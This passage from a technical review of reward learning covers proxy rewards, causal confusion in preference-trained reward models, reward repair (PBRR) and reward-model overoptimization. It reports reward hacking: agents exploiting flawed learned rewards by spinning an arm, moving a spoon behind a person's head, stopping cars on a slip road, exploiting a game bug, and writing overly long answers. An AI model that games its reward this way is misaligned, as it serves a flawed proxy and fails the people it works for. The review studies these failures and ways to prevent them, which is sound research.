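The all-or-nothing reward was less reliable than this suggests. In the main experiment, the model learned both instructions in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Each batch contained 1,536 replies, so if only one reply in 10,000 follows both instructions, most batches contain none and every reply in those batches scores 0. Success then depends on enough fully correct replies turning up early.

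An unequal start didn't always cause a stall either. For some pairs of instructions, the model quickly learned both with partial credit and sometimes failed with the all-or-nothing reward. Shang and colleagues also cite work in which fully correct replies were almost absent at first. There, training with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing rewards did better than using all-or-nothing rewards from the start.

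Following only the easier instruction resembles a more general pattern shown in *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019). An agent that learns from its own behaviour can pass through a series of plateaus, learning one thing at a time even when learning several at once would be faster. What it has already learned determines which data it collects next.

The aim here is to follow both instructions, so the true reward is the all-or-nothing one. The policy trained on the proxy therefore stalls, which makes the proxy's error harmful. In the theorem about beneficial errors, the policy trained on the true reward stalls instead.

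### Robots that stand still

For a simulated robot learning to walk, standing still is an obvious mediocre behaviour. A robot that stands still collects any reward for staying upright, while one that tries to walk usually falls at first. No study appears to have tested Shang and colleagues' theorem on such a task, so applying it here is an analogy.

The closest case is in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018). The standard reward for a simulated humanoid in MuJoCo includes 5 points for every step until it falls, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns almost 5,000 points, twice the success threshold used in one earlier study. Mania and colleagues found that these bonuses led their algorithm to policies that just stood still. They removed the bonus during training but kept it in the final score, and their best policies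 reached over 11,500.

So they trained on a proxy that left out the reward for a mediocre behaviour, and evaluated the policy on the true reward. But their algorithm makes random changes to the parameters of a simple linear policy, so the softmax update rule doesn't apply. They also left out the reward deliberately, whereas a reward model would have to do so by accident.

An entry described in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) used a similar fix for a simulated human skeleton. The original reward penalized standing still so little that the agents never moved. The team made the total reward for standing still slightly negative, while moving at the right speed still earned 10 points. *DTC* (2023) describes a common problem for legged robots on real terrain tasks, where a few agents can score above average by standing still while most of the others fail.

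Removing the reward for standing can also backfire. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) trained a two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for staying up, ten times at each setting, and scored all the policies without the bonus. With a bonus of 5, the robot balanced but never stepped forward. With no bonus, it fell forward and didn't discover how to walk. A bonus of 1 worked best by far, so training on this proxy gave better results than training on the reward used for scoring. This resembles the stepping-stone case, since a robot that can stay upright has learned part of what walking requires.

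Reda and colleagues also found that standing still was a bigger trap when the policy chose target angles for the joints instead of forces, because constant angles are enough to hold a pose. This fits the idea that a mediocre behaviour is most harmful when the policy can find it easily. To avoid the trap, they first trained the robot from more varied starting positions.

On the quadruped tasks, where QPA led early, a similar trap might have slowed the agent trained on the true reward. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes an uprightness term in the Quadruped-walk reward. If that term gives a motionless robot a fair amount of reward, the agent could settle on standing still. QPA uses PEBBLE's pre-training for novelty, which might then have helped by making other movements more common from the start, whatever the learned reward was like.

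This explanation only partly matches the order of events. In the worked example, the policy trained on the true reward learns faster at first, and the policy trained on the altered reward overtakes it only after it stalls. For the explanation to fit the quadruped tasks, the baseline would have had to reach its plateau very early and then escape in time to overtake QPA. Recordings of the baseline robot from the period when it was behind would show whether it was standing still. Even if it was, that wouldn't explain why QPA's progress flattened later.

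## When a misspecified reward helps a control policy and when it misleads it

Beneficial errors are one case of the optimal reward problem, which control researchers have studied since about 2010. The problem is to find which reward a given agent should train on to achieve a high true reward, and the answer is often not the true reward itself. But nobody chooses a preference-trained reward by solving this problem. Such a reward can predict nearly every comparison correctly and still lead a robot to fail at its task.

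### The optimal reward problem

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trace the idea to a 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg. A designer has a fixed agent, a task with a true reward and a set $\mathcal R$ of candidate rewards. The agent learns from one candidate $\hat r$, which produces a history of experience $h$, and the designer adds up the true reward $R(h)$ collected along the way. The optimal reward is the candidate with the highest expected total:

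$$\hat r^* = \arg\max_{\hat r\in\mathcal R}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(h)\mid \text{the agent learns from } \hat r\big].$$

The 2010 paper solved this by exhaustive search, which works only for small sets of candidates.

If the true reward is one of the candidates, the optimal reward does at least as well as the true one. It can do better only if the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour when it learns from the true reward. The agent may fall short because of limits on its memory, planning, computing time or amount of experience. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, calls agents with such limits bounded.

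Suppose an agent plans only two steps ahead. A coin worth 1 lies one step to its left and a prize worth 10 lies four steps to its right, and taking either ends the episode. With the true reward, the coin is the only reward within reach of the agent's plans, so the agent takes it and scores 1. Now suppose the designer sets the coin's reward to 0 and adds a reward of 0.1 for each step to the right. The agent walks right, reaches the prize and scores 10 on the true reward. An agent that plans four steps ahead would reach the prize with the true reward, so it doesn't need the change.

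The best reward therefore depends on the agent and how long it trains, as well as on the task. This is consistent with an agent learning faster at first on a learned reward but ending with lower performance.

In the coin example, the designer could also have kept the true reward and given the agent an estimate of the value of the state where each plan ends. *Optimal Rewards Versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, 2011) shows that for many planning agents, changing the reward is the more general method, because it can produce any behaviour that such an estimate can, but the reverse isn't true. It also worked better when the agents had limits besides a short horizon.

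In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the existence of better rewards for limited agents "weak mitigation" of those limits. A designer still has to find such a reward, which also takes computation. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis reduced this computation by adjusting the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. But their method only works for agents that plan by looking ahead, and the agents in preference-based experiments learn by trial and error.

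### Learning an added reward during training

Zheng and colleagues extended the gradient approach to policy gradient agents. The policy trains on the sum $r + \lambda r_\eta$, where $r$ is the true reward, $r_\eta$ is an added reward from a neural network with parameters $\eta$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Each policy update changes the policy's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The method then works out how a change in $\eta$ would have changed $\theta'$, and how that would have changed the expected true return $J$:

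$$\nabla_\eta J = \nabla_{\theta'}J\cdot\nabla_\eta\theta'.$$

The method raises the added reward for leaning forward if a higher reward makes the updated policy lean forward more and leaning forward earns more true reward. It updates the policy to increase both rewards, but it adjusts the added reward only to increase the true one.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on five MuJoCo robots with a delayed true reward, which the agent received as a lump sum every 10, 20 or 40 steps. The baseline was PPO on the delayed reward. Each agent trained for a million steps, with ten runs per setting. At a delay of 20 steps, the added reward improved performance significantly on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Humanoid, and made it worse on Ant. A constant bonus for every step, tuned separately for each robot, helped on only two of the five.

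In another version, the policy trained only on the added reward, although the true reward still guided changes to the added reward. This worked about as well as training on the sum of the two rewards on three robots, worse on Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the agent must therefore have outperformed the baseline without training directly on the true reward.

The delay limits what we can conclude from these results about the quadruped tasks. The added reward arrives at every step, so it may mostly restore the timing that the delay removed. The quadruped agents received their true reward at every step, and Zheng and colleagues report no MuJoCo results without a delay.

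Zheng and colleagues' Atari experiments used the ordinary game score. Agents with the added reward outperformed the baseline in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine. But the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for the added reward and plotted the best results, while the baseline kept its default settings. Some of the advantage may come from this search.

Researchers have since tried other ways to learn or design helpful rewards. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) describes a method that uses evolution to tune rewards based on game points, and proposes another that keeps the motivation behind the added reward close to that behind the true reward. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Devidze treats both faster learning and preventing unintended behaviour as goals of reward design.

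These methods need the true reward to find a better one. A preference-trained reward model learns to predict an overseer's answers. Its loss doesn't measure whether the reward helps the agent learn, so any such help is a side effect.

### Rewards that pass the test and fail the robot

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a reward model can predict preferences well and still badly mislead an agent trained on it. They took an expert policy trained on the true reward, mixed in different amounts of random action, and recorded 324 trajectories. A script then used the true reward to pick the better trajectory in each of the 52,326 possible pairs. They fitted a reward model to these preferences, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for a million steps.

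In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two tasks, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. Each result is the average of three runs.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | True reward, agent trained on learned reward | True reward, baseline | Success, agent trained on learned reward | Success, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10% | 83% |
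| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1% | 97% |

The agents in these failures found behaviour that earned a high learned reward, so poor optimisation doesn't explain the failures. In Reacher, the failed policy earned 45.0 on the learned reward, while the much better baseline policy earned only 3.4.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun. In the training data, fast movement was correlated with slightly higher true reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. This weight hardly affected the model's accuracy on that data because the recorded arms never spun very fast. The new agent could spin much faster, so even a small weight on speed produced a large learned reward.

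In the feeding task, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon in one direction, when it should have favoured a short distance to the mouth. Moving in that direction shortens the distance until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the agent kept moving the spoon until it was behind the person's head.

More comparisons didn't reliably help the agent. In Reacher, going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 raised the reward model's accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. The larger set is less varied than its size suggests, because it comes from only 324 trajectories by noisy versions of one expert.

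### What makes the confusion worse

Irrelevant inputs were one cause. The true reward in Reacher depends only on the distance to the target and the force used, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. Tien and colleagues found that performance improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs they removed. In the feeding task, removing them didn't help, because the misleading input was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

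Wrong answers also did much more damage to the policies than to the reward model's measured accuracy. One simulated overseer answered at random when two trajectories were close in quality, which made fewer than 3% of its answers wrong in one experiment. The reward model's accuracy stayed at least as high as with a perfect overseer, but the agent did far worse. Similarly, REED lost its lead on Quadruped-walk when 10% of the answers were wrong.

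Missing inputs caused a similar problem. In separate runs of the feeding task, the agent succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model received information about the food, and 4% of the time when it didn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the same information, so it was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task.

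Performance rose steadily with reward model size only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. For one pair of models, Tien and colleagues measured the distance from the true reward using a metric that ignores reward scale and potential-based shaping. The larger model was closer to the true reward on the training data (0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the behaviour that the new agents produced (0.71 against 0.60).

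Tien and colleagues also tried collecting comparisons during training, as PEBBLE and QPA do. They repeated the cycle 50 times, each time comparing ten new trajectories from the latest policy with each other and with the older ones. The policies still performed poorly, so fresh feedback alone doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

HalfCheetah, a running robot, was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons, the agent trained on the learned reward scored 2,968, against 3,447 for the baseline. With 52,326 comparisons, it scored only 1,237, but this time the learned reward was higher for the baseline's policy than for the agent's, so the optimisation was at fault. Tien and colleagues attribute the better learned rewards to the simplicity of the task, since the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs. Itch scratching depends on a combination of position,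 movement and force, and performance on it improved drastically when the reward model received an extra input that directly indicated a successful scratch.

### When a better agent gets a worse result

A flaw in a proxy reward does no harm if the agent can't exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as agents become more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on these proxies and mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

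With five of the nine proxies, larger networks led to lower true reward. In four of these, true reward fell suddenly at some network size, and the agent began to behave in a different way. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journey times, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the other cars. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left the stopped cars stuck.

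Longer training had a similar effect in Riverraid, where the proxy penalised jerky movement too little. The true reward rose with the proxy at first and then fell. Pan and colleagues didn't compare these agents with one trained on the true reward, so the results don't show whether the proxy ever gave an early advantage.

In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even for policies that exploited the proxy. The correlation was highest early in training. Checking a proxy on early behaviour can therefore make it look safer than it is.

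The other four proxies did no harm as networks grew. One rewarded a Riverraid pilot for surviving without shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints, although some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level. A misspecified reward can remain useful if the skills it teaches also earn true reward.

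*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of the harmful case for systems that generate outputs such as text. It writes the learned reward as

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s,$$

where $q$ is the true probability that a person accepts the output, $s$ is a feature that goes with acceptance in the training data without causing it, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the true part. Suppose $\alpha = 0.4$. An output with $q=1$ and $s=0$ then scores 0.4, and one with $q=0$ and $s=1$ scores 0.6. If the second kind is rare in the data, the reward still predicts most answers correctly, but training makes the second kind more common.

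### Telling the reward model why

One way to reduce this confusion is to ask the overseer for a reason along with each answer. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, turn a reason such as "the cube is larger" into a vector $\psi$ with a language model. A second network turns each trajectory $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$, which their method, ReCouPLe, splits into a part along $\psi$ and a remainder:

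$$\phi_\parallel(\tau) = \frac{\phi(\tau)^\top\psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_\perp(\tau)=\phi(\tau)-\phi_\parallel(\tau).$$

Training makes the part along the reason explain the overseer's choice between the two trajectories. The stricter version of the method also pushes the reward from the remainder towards the same value for both trajectories, so that other features can't explain the choice.

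In Hwang and colleagues' main test, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube always had the same colour within each task, so a reward model could succeed by using colour instead of size. When they swapped the colours, a standard reward model's accuracy on the picking task fell from 98% to 54%. ReCouPLe, trained on the picking task and one other, scored 82% with the colours swapped.

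The effect was larger when the models worked from images. With swapped colours, the standard model was right only 17% of the time, well below chance, which suggests that it relied mostly on colour. ReCouPLe reached 71% after training on two tasks and 96% after four. Agents trained on its rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on the other learned rewards. On one of four tasks without images, however, ReCouPLe was less accurate than a standard model trained on all the tasks together.

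A program supplied the reasons in these experiments, and they were always relevant, whereas people may give reasons that are incomplete or wrong. Hwang and colleagues also compared their policies only with policies trained on other learned rewards, not the true reward, so the study shows how to make a learned reward less misleading but not how to make it better than the true reward for training.

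### Repairing a flawed reward

Another approach keeps a hand-written reward for the useful signal it contains and corrects it only where it misleads. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* introduces a method for this called preference-based reward repair, or PBRR. It trains the agent on

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

where $g$ is a correction that starts at zero.

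PBRR needs a second policy, the reference policy, which can perform quite poorly. In each round, the agent trains on the current reward, and the overseer then compares the resulting policy's trajectories with the reference policy's. If the agent has found a way to exploit the proxy, the comparison is likely to reveal it. PBRR then updates $g$ and starts the next round.

The usual preference loss leaves open how to fix a wrong ranking. It could raise the reward of the preferred trajectory or lower that of the rejected one. PBRR adds two terms that favour the second option:

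$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}}+g) + \lambda_1\mathcal L^+ + \lambda_2\mathcal L^-.$$

$\mathcal L^+$ covers the pairs that the proxy already ranks correctly and penalises any correction to either trajectory. $\mathcal L^-$ covers the remaining pairs and penalises corrections only to the preferred trajectory. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so comparisons can eventually override both terms.

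For example, suppose an agent can choose one of 100 options. The proxy wrongly scores a bad option highest and the best option second, and the reference policy always picks a mediocre option. The agent picks the bad option, the overseer prefers the mediocre one, and PBRR lowers the score of the bad one. After this single comparison, the best option has the highest score. If the pairs were chosen at random, it would take about 50 comparisons on average for the bad option to appear in one.

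If PBRR raised the mediocre option's score instead, the agent might copy the reference policy. This happened in the paper's small grid world with the ordinary preference loss. PBRR can also stop too early. If the corrected reward leads to an option that is better than the reference but not the best, the proxy's ranking agrees with the overseer's, so PBRR makes no further changes.

### Guarantees and results for PBRR

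The paper proves a bound on cumulative regret, the total amount by which the policies fall short of the best policy over $T$ rounds. The bound grows with $\sqrt T$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The bound matches that of an earlier preference-based method up to a constant factor. The proof assumes that a trajectory's return is a linear function of known features and that the overseer follows the Bradley-Terry model.

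The bound also requires a version of PBRR that compares two other policies whenever comparing the usual pair would provide too little information. The experiments left this step out because it isn't practical with neural networks, so the bound doesn't cover the method tested. For the simpler version, the paper proves that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy, given unlimited, error-free comparisons judged by regret.

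The experiments used Pan and colleagues' pandemic, insulin and traffic tasks, plus a grid world where an agent waters tomatoes. Each round used 361 comparisons in the traffic task and grid world, 1,521 in the insulin task and 6,241 in the pandemic task. After two rounds, PBRR did better than every other method on all tasks but traffic, where it tied with a method that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or outperformed the other methods on every task, and it always did better than its reference policy. An agent trained on the true reward served as an upper bound. The results are averages over three runs.

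In the grid world, a sprinkler makes dry tomatoes look watered, so the proxy reward favors standing next to the sprinkler. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward learned from scratch instead rewarded the agent for being at a tomato, whether or not it had already watered it, so the agent stayed at a single tomato. Adding REED's next-state prediction made learning from scratch even worse here.

PBRR also beat the method from *Residual Reward Models*, which learns an added correction with the ordinary loss and doesn't compare the agent with a reference policy. In the grid world, that method collected comparisons only from behaviour near the sprinkler, so it never learned about the tomatoes elsewhere. PBRR worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with the original ones, so the reference policy seems to help mainly by adding different behaviour to the comparisons.

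A repaired reward can still fail when new agents train on it for longer than agents did during the repair. In the paper's experiments, performance under longer training held or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually declined in the insulin task. These results suggest training a new policy for about as long as the policies used during the repair were trained.

### Conditions for help and harm

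No study varies all the relevant conditions on the same task, but comparing these results suggests which ones matter. A different reward can only help if the true reward leaves the agent room to improve. In Tien and colleagues' three main tasks, the baseline succeeded 83% to 99% of the time, so the learned reward could raise performance only slightly but could lower it a lot. Zheng and colleagues' delayed rewards left much more room for improvement. On the quadruped tasks, the baseline had the most room to improve early on, while it was still learning, which is consistent with a temporary lead.

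What the reward model has to learn also matters. The true reward on the quadruped tasks depends on posture and speed, so it is more like HalfCheetah's reward than the reward for scratching an itch. A model fitted to a modest number of comparisons might get such a reward roughly right. This could explain why learned rewards do well on some locomotion tasks, and it's a reason not to expect them to do as well when a robot has to feed someone.

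A flaw in the reward does more harm once the agent can reach the behaviour that the reward overrates. Pan and colleagues' agents reached it with larger networks and longer training, so a reward that is harmless or even helpful early in training may mislead the same agent later. Feedback can correct this if it covers the new behaviour and changes the right part of the reward. Zheng and colleagues' method uses the true reward to do this, while PBRR uses a contrasting policy and a loss that favours lowering rewards over raising them.

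QPA's agent kept training after its reward model stopped receiving comparisons, which is when uncorrected flaws in the reward would start to matter. But new agents trained on REED's frozen reward on Quadruped-walk showed that freezing a reward isn't always harmful.

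## Reward models that are accurate only near the current policy

A reward model learns from the clips the overseer has compared. If they all show the agent's recent behaviour, a few comparisons may make the model accurate about that behaviour, though it may still be wrong about everything else. This could explain both why the agent learns faster at first, while new comparisons cover its latest behaviour, and why it stalls once they no longer do.

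### Comparing what the agent does now

Methods such as PEBBLE usually pick clips from the whole replay buffer, at random or by choosing pairs on which several reward networks disagree. Hu and colleagues noticed that many of these clips show behaviour the agent no longer produces. They call this query-policy misalignment, where a query is a pair of clips for the overseer to compare. An answer about old behaviour may improve the reward model overall, but it does little to help an agent that will rarely behave that way again.

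QPA picks its clips at random from the last ten trajectories on locomotion tasks and the last 30 or 60 on robot-arm tasks. A locomotion episode lasts 1,000 steps, so ten trajectories cover the last 10,000 steps. Under hybrid replay, half of each training batch comes from these same trajectories, so the critic trains heavily on the behaviour that the overseer has just judged.

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing segments in a small navigation task, each starting with a random pair. After that, random choice and choice by disagreement often produced segments far from the agent's current path. QPA's rule produced segments close to the path, and the agent learned much better with it.

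On three locomotion tasks, they also measured how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the compared clips. The likelihood was low for PEBBLE. When they gave PEBBLE QPA's selection rule and changed nothing else, both the likelihood and the agent's true reward rose considerably.

Performance fell when Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole replay buffer. They tested this because older clips might contain good behaviour that the agent found by chance and then lost. They argue that a random draw from old experience finds high-reward behaviour only by luck, and otherwise wastes an answer. On Quadruped-run, widening the recent buffer from ten trajectories to 50 didn't help either. If the buffer is very small, though, two clips from it may look so similar that comparing them reveals little.

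The overseer made few comparisons in all these tests. The results suggest how to use a limited number of comparisons, but they don't show that covering more behaviour is harmful when comparisons are plentiful.

### What local accuracy guarantees

Hu and colleagues give an error bound to explain why accuracy near the current policy is so useful. Let $d^\pi$ be the visitation distribution, which describes how often the policy $\pi$ reaches each state and action. Suppose that, on average over $d^\pi$, the learned reward is within $\epsilon_r$ of the true reward, and the critic's estimate is within $\epsilon_Q$ of the exact Q-function for the learned reward. Then the critic's average error relative to the true Q-function is at most

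$$\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \epsilon_Q.$$

The first term adds up the reward errors over all future steps, $\epsilon_r + \gamma\epsilon_r + \gamma^2\epsilon_r + \dots$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an average reward error of 0.01 can cause an average error of 1 in the Q-values. The proof assumes the next state and action have the same distribution as the current ones. This is roughly true for a robot in a steady gait, but not at the start of an episode.

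Behaviour that the policy never produces has no effect on either term, so the reward model can be completely wrong about it. But every update changes the policy and therefore $d^\pi$, and the bound doesn't limit how large $\epsilon_r$ can become for the new policy.

The bound also can't explain how QPA could get ahead of the baseline. Even if both errors were zero, QPA's critic would only match the true Q-function, which the baseline's critic is also trained to approximate. The bound helps explain how QPA gets close to the baseline with few comparisons, but getting ahead requires a learned reward that is easier to learn from than the true one.

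### How local comparisons could cause both a lead and a stall

Local comparisons could make a reward easier to learn from by exaggerating small differences in the agent's current behaviour. Suppose the true reward equals a robot's speed, up to a maximum of 1 m/s. Early in training the robot moves at between 0.1 and 0.3 m/s, and the overseer compares clips from that range. If the overseer makes no mistakes, the reward model can lower its loss by widening the gap between the scores of slower and faster clips, up to the limits set by PEBBLE's tanh. It might then learn a reward such as $\tanh(10(v-0.2))$, where $v$ is the speed.

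| Speeds compared | Difference in true reward | Difference in learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.3 m/s | 0.2 | 1.52 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 m/s | 0.2 | 0.0007 |

At first, the gap between the rewards for slow and fast movement is more than seven times as large under the learned reward as under the true reward. Once the robot reaches 0.6 m/s, speeding up earns it almost no additional learned reward. The learned reward still ranks every speed correctly, so measuring its accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Training on new comparisons between faster clips would widen the gaps between their scores again.

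Razin and colleagues' language-model experiment fits the first half of this explanation. Their learned rewards had higher variance on Pythia's replies when more of the comparisons were between replies Pythia had written. For the robots, the explanation is still a guess, because Hu and colleagues don't report how much QPA's reward varies between behaviours at different stages of training.

QPA's reward model keeps training on old comparisons along with new ones, so it should be fairly accurate about the agent's earlier behaviour as well as its current behaviour. It would be less accurate about behaviour the agent hasn't reached yet. How much that matters may depend on the method, since new agents learned Quadruped-walk quickly on a frozen REED reward.

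### When the comparisons stop

QPA also switches from hybrid to ordinary replay when feedback ends, which is near step 300,000 on the quadruped tasks. If the replay buffer still holds all earlier experience at that point, the last 10,000 steps make up about 3% of it. The switch therefore reduces their share of each batch from slightly more than half to about 3%.

Both terms of the error bound can therefore grow from that point on, the reward error because nobody corrects the reward model on new behaviour, and the critic's error because the critic trains less on that behaviour. A run that kept hybrid replay after the last comparison would separate the two effects, but Hu and colleagues don't report one.

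Christiano and colleagues trained some agents using only comparisons collected at the start of training. This confound doesn't apply to these agents, because they were trained with policy gradient methods, which have no replay buffer. On the MuJoCo tasks, they did poorly even though their reward models learned from 700 scripted answers, the same number as in the ordinary runs.

In Pong, such agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. Christiano and colleagues blame the shift in the agent's behaviour, which left the reward model with only part of the true reward. The overseer's answers were correct but didn't cover enough of the game. An untrained player rarely wins a point, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones.

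This test is harsher than QPA's schedule, in which feedback follows the agent for hundreds of thousands of steps before it ends. In Christiano and colleagues' normal runs, it never ended. On Atari games, after 500 initial comparisons, the rate after $T$ frames was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}.$$

After 50 million frames, the rate of comparisons is one eleventh of its initial value. About a quarter of the comparisons up to that point come in the second half of those frames. The schedule is a compromise between having a good reward model early and correcting it as the agent reaches new states. The Atari reward models also trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that old behaviour didn't outweigh new behaviour.

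### Refitting a reward model to old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how a reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes. In their toy task, the agent picks a point in a square, and the true reward is a surface with many hills. They trained a reward model with only four hidden units on comparisons between points that the starting policy picked near the centre.

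The reward model's accuracy on pairs of points from the current policy was high at first but fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward improved for a while and then got worse.

After 200,000 samples, Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model to the same comparisons, without collecting any new answers. This time they gave each comparison the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_w)\,\pi_{\text{now}}(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_w)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(a_l)},$$

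where $a_w$ is the preferred point and $a_l$ the rejected one. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to pick each point, the comparison counts nine times. The refitted model was more accurate near the current policy, and the agent improved again. After three rounds of training the policy was close to optimal, whereas standard training stagnated.

Refitting works in this task because a model with four hidden units can't represent the whole surface, and the weights move its errors to places the policy has left. Ackermann and colleagues show that, for such a model, the best fit to one policy's behaviour generally isn't the best fit to another's. Even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy may therefore not lead to the best policy.

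A stall after feedback ends could have this cause, but it could also occur because no comparison shows the new behaviour. Reweighting can't help in that case. For example, if no labelled clip shows a robot trotting, reweighting the clips adds no information about how good a trot is.

Reweighting is also hard to apply to long clips, because the weight for each comparison is the product of the ratios for all its actions. Suppose the current policy is 10% more likely than the old one to take each action in two 50-step segments. The weight for that comparison is then $1.1^{100}$, or nearly 14,000, so a few comparisons could dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the refitted model's error grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

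In their language-model experiments, they flattened the weights to avoid extreme values, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.014. On a summarisation task with Pythia-1B, a larger reward model served as the true reward. Over three runs, it scored the policy's summary higher than the reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% of the time after training with refitted reward models.

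Refitting may not account for most of the improvement. The method also changes the KL penalty to keep the policy near its most recent version instead of its starting point. In a comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. The toy task is better evidence that restoring accuracy near the current policy can end a stall, because it used the weights without flattening.

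### Levelling off and getting worse

Progress flattened in QPA's experiments, while the true reward in the toy task eventually fell. A policy may level off because the learned reward no longer distinguishes good behaviour from better behaviour, as in the speed example. If the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising, the learned reward must be giving higher scores to worse behaviour.

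An average over several runs can hide the difference, because it stays flat if some runs improve while others get worse. QPA's final scores on Quadruped-walk varied enough for this to be possible.

Ackermann and colleagues use the term "overoptimisation" when quality stagnates or falls as the learned reward rises. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses it only for the range in which increasing the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

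Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements in language models. A reward model with six billion parameters served as the true reward and labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. Gao and colleagues fitted smaller reward models to most of these labels, froze them, and trained policies on them. The true reward first rose and then fell. Its gain followed the formula

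$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$. It returns to zero at $e\,d^*$, so a policy that moves about 2.7 times as far as the peak ends up no better than it started. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which means a later and higher peak.

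Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall alone. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Choosing high-scoring replies then partly selects for noise, but a higher learned reward still means a higher true reward on average. If the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, each extra point of learned reward brings 0.75 points of true reward.

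Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy trained with that reward model can then write answers far longer than anyone wants.

Gao and colleagues also estimated how much fresh comparisons could help. If the reward model is refit for each of $k$ equal stages of training, the formula predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. With two stages, the gain at the original peak distance $d^*$ would be 69% higher. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same after each refit, which they didn't test.

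Another defence is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores, so that the policy can't exploit an error in just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that this reduced overoptimization, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented it. When 25% of the training labels were wrong, a single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which hurt performance. QPA uses one reward network, so it lacks this protection. PEBBLE uses three but takes their average, which a large error in one network can still inflate.

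### A recent case of decline

Overoptimisation also occurs with newer language models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judge models that read two stories and pick the better one. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, served as the true reward. Smaller judges learned to imitate its verdicts, and the policies then trained on the smaller judges' preferences. These judges compared new stories throughout policy training but were not trained further on them.

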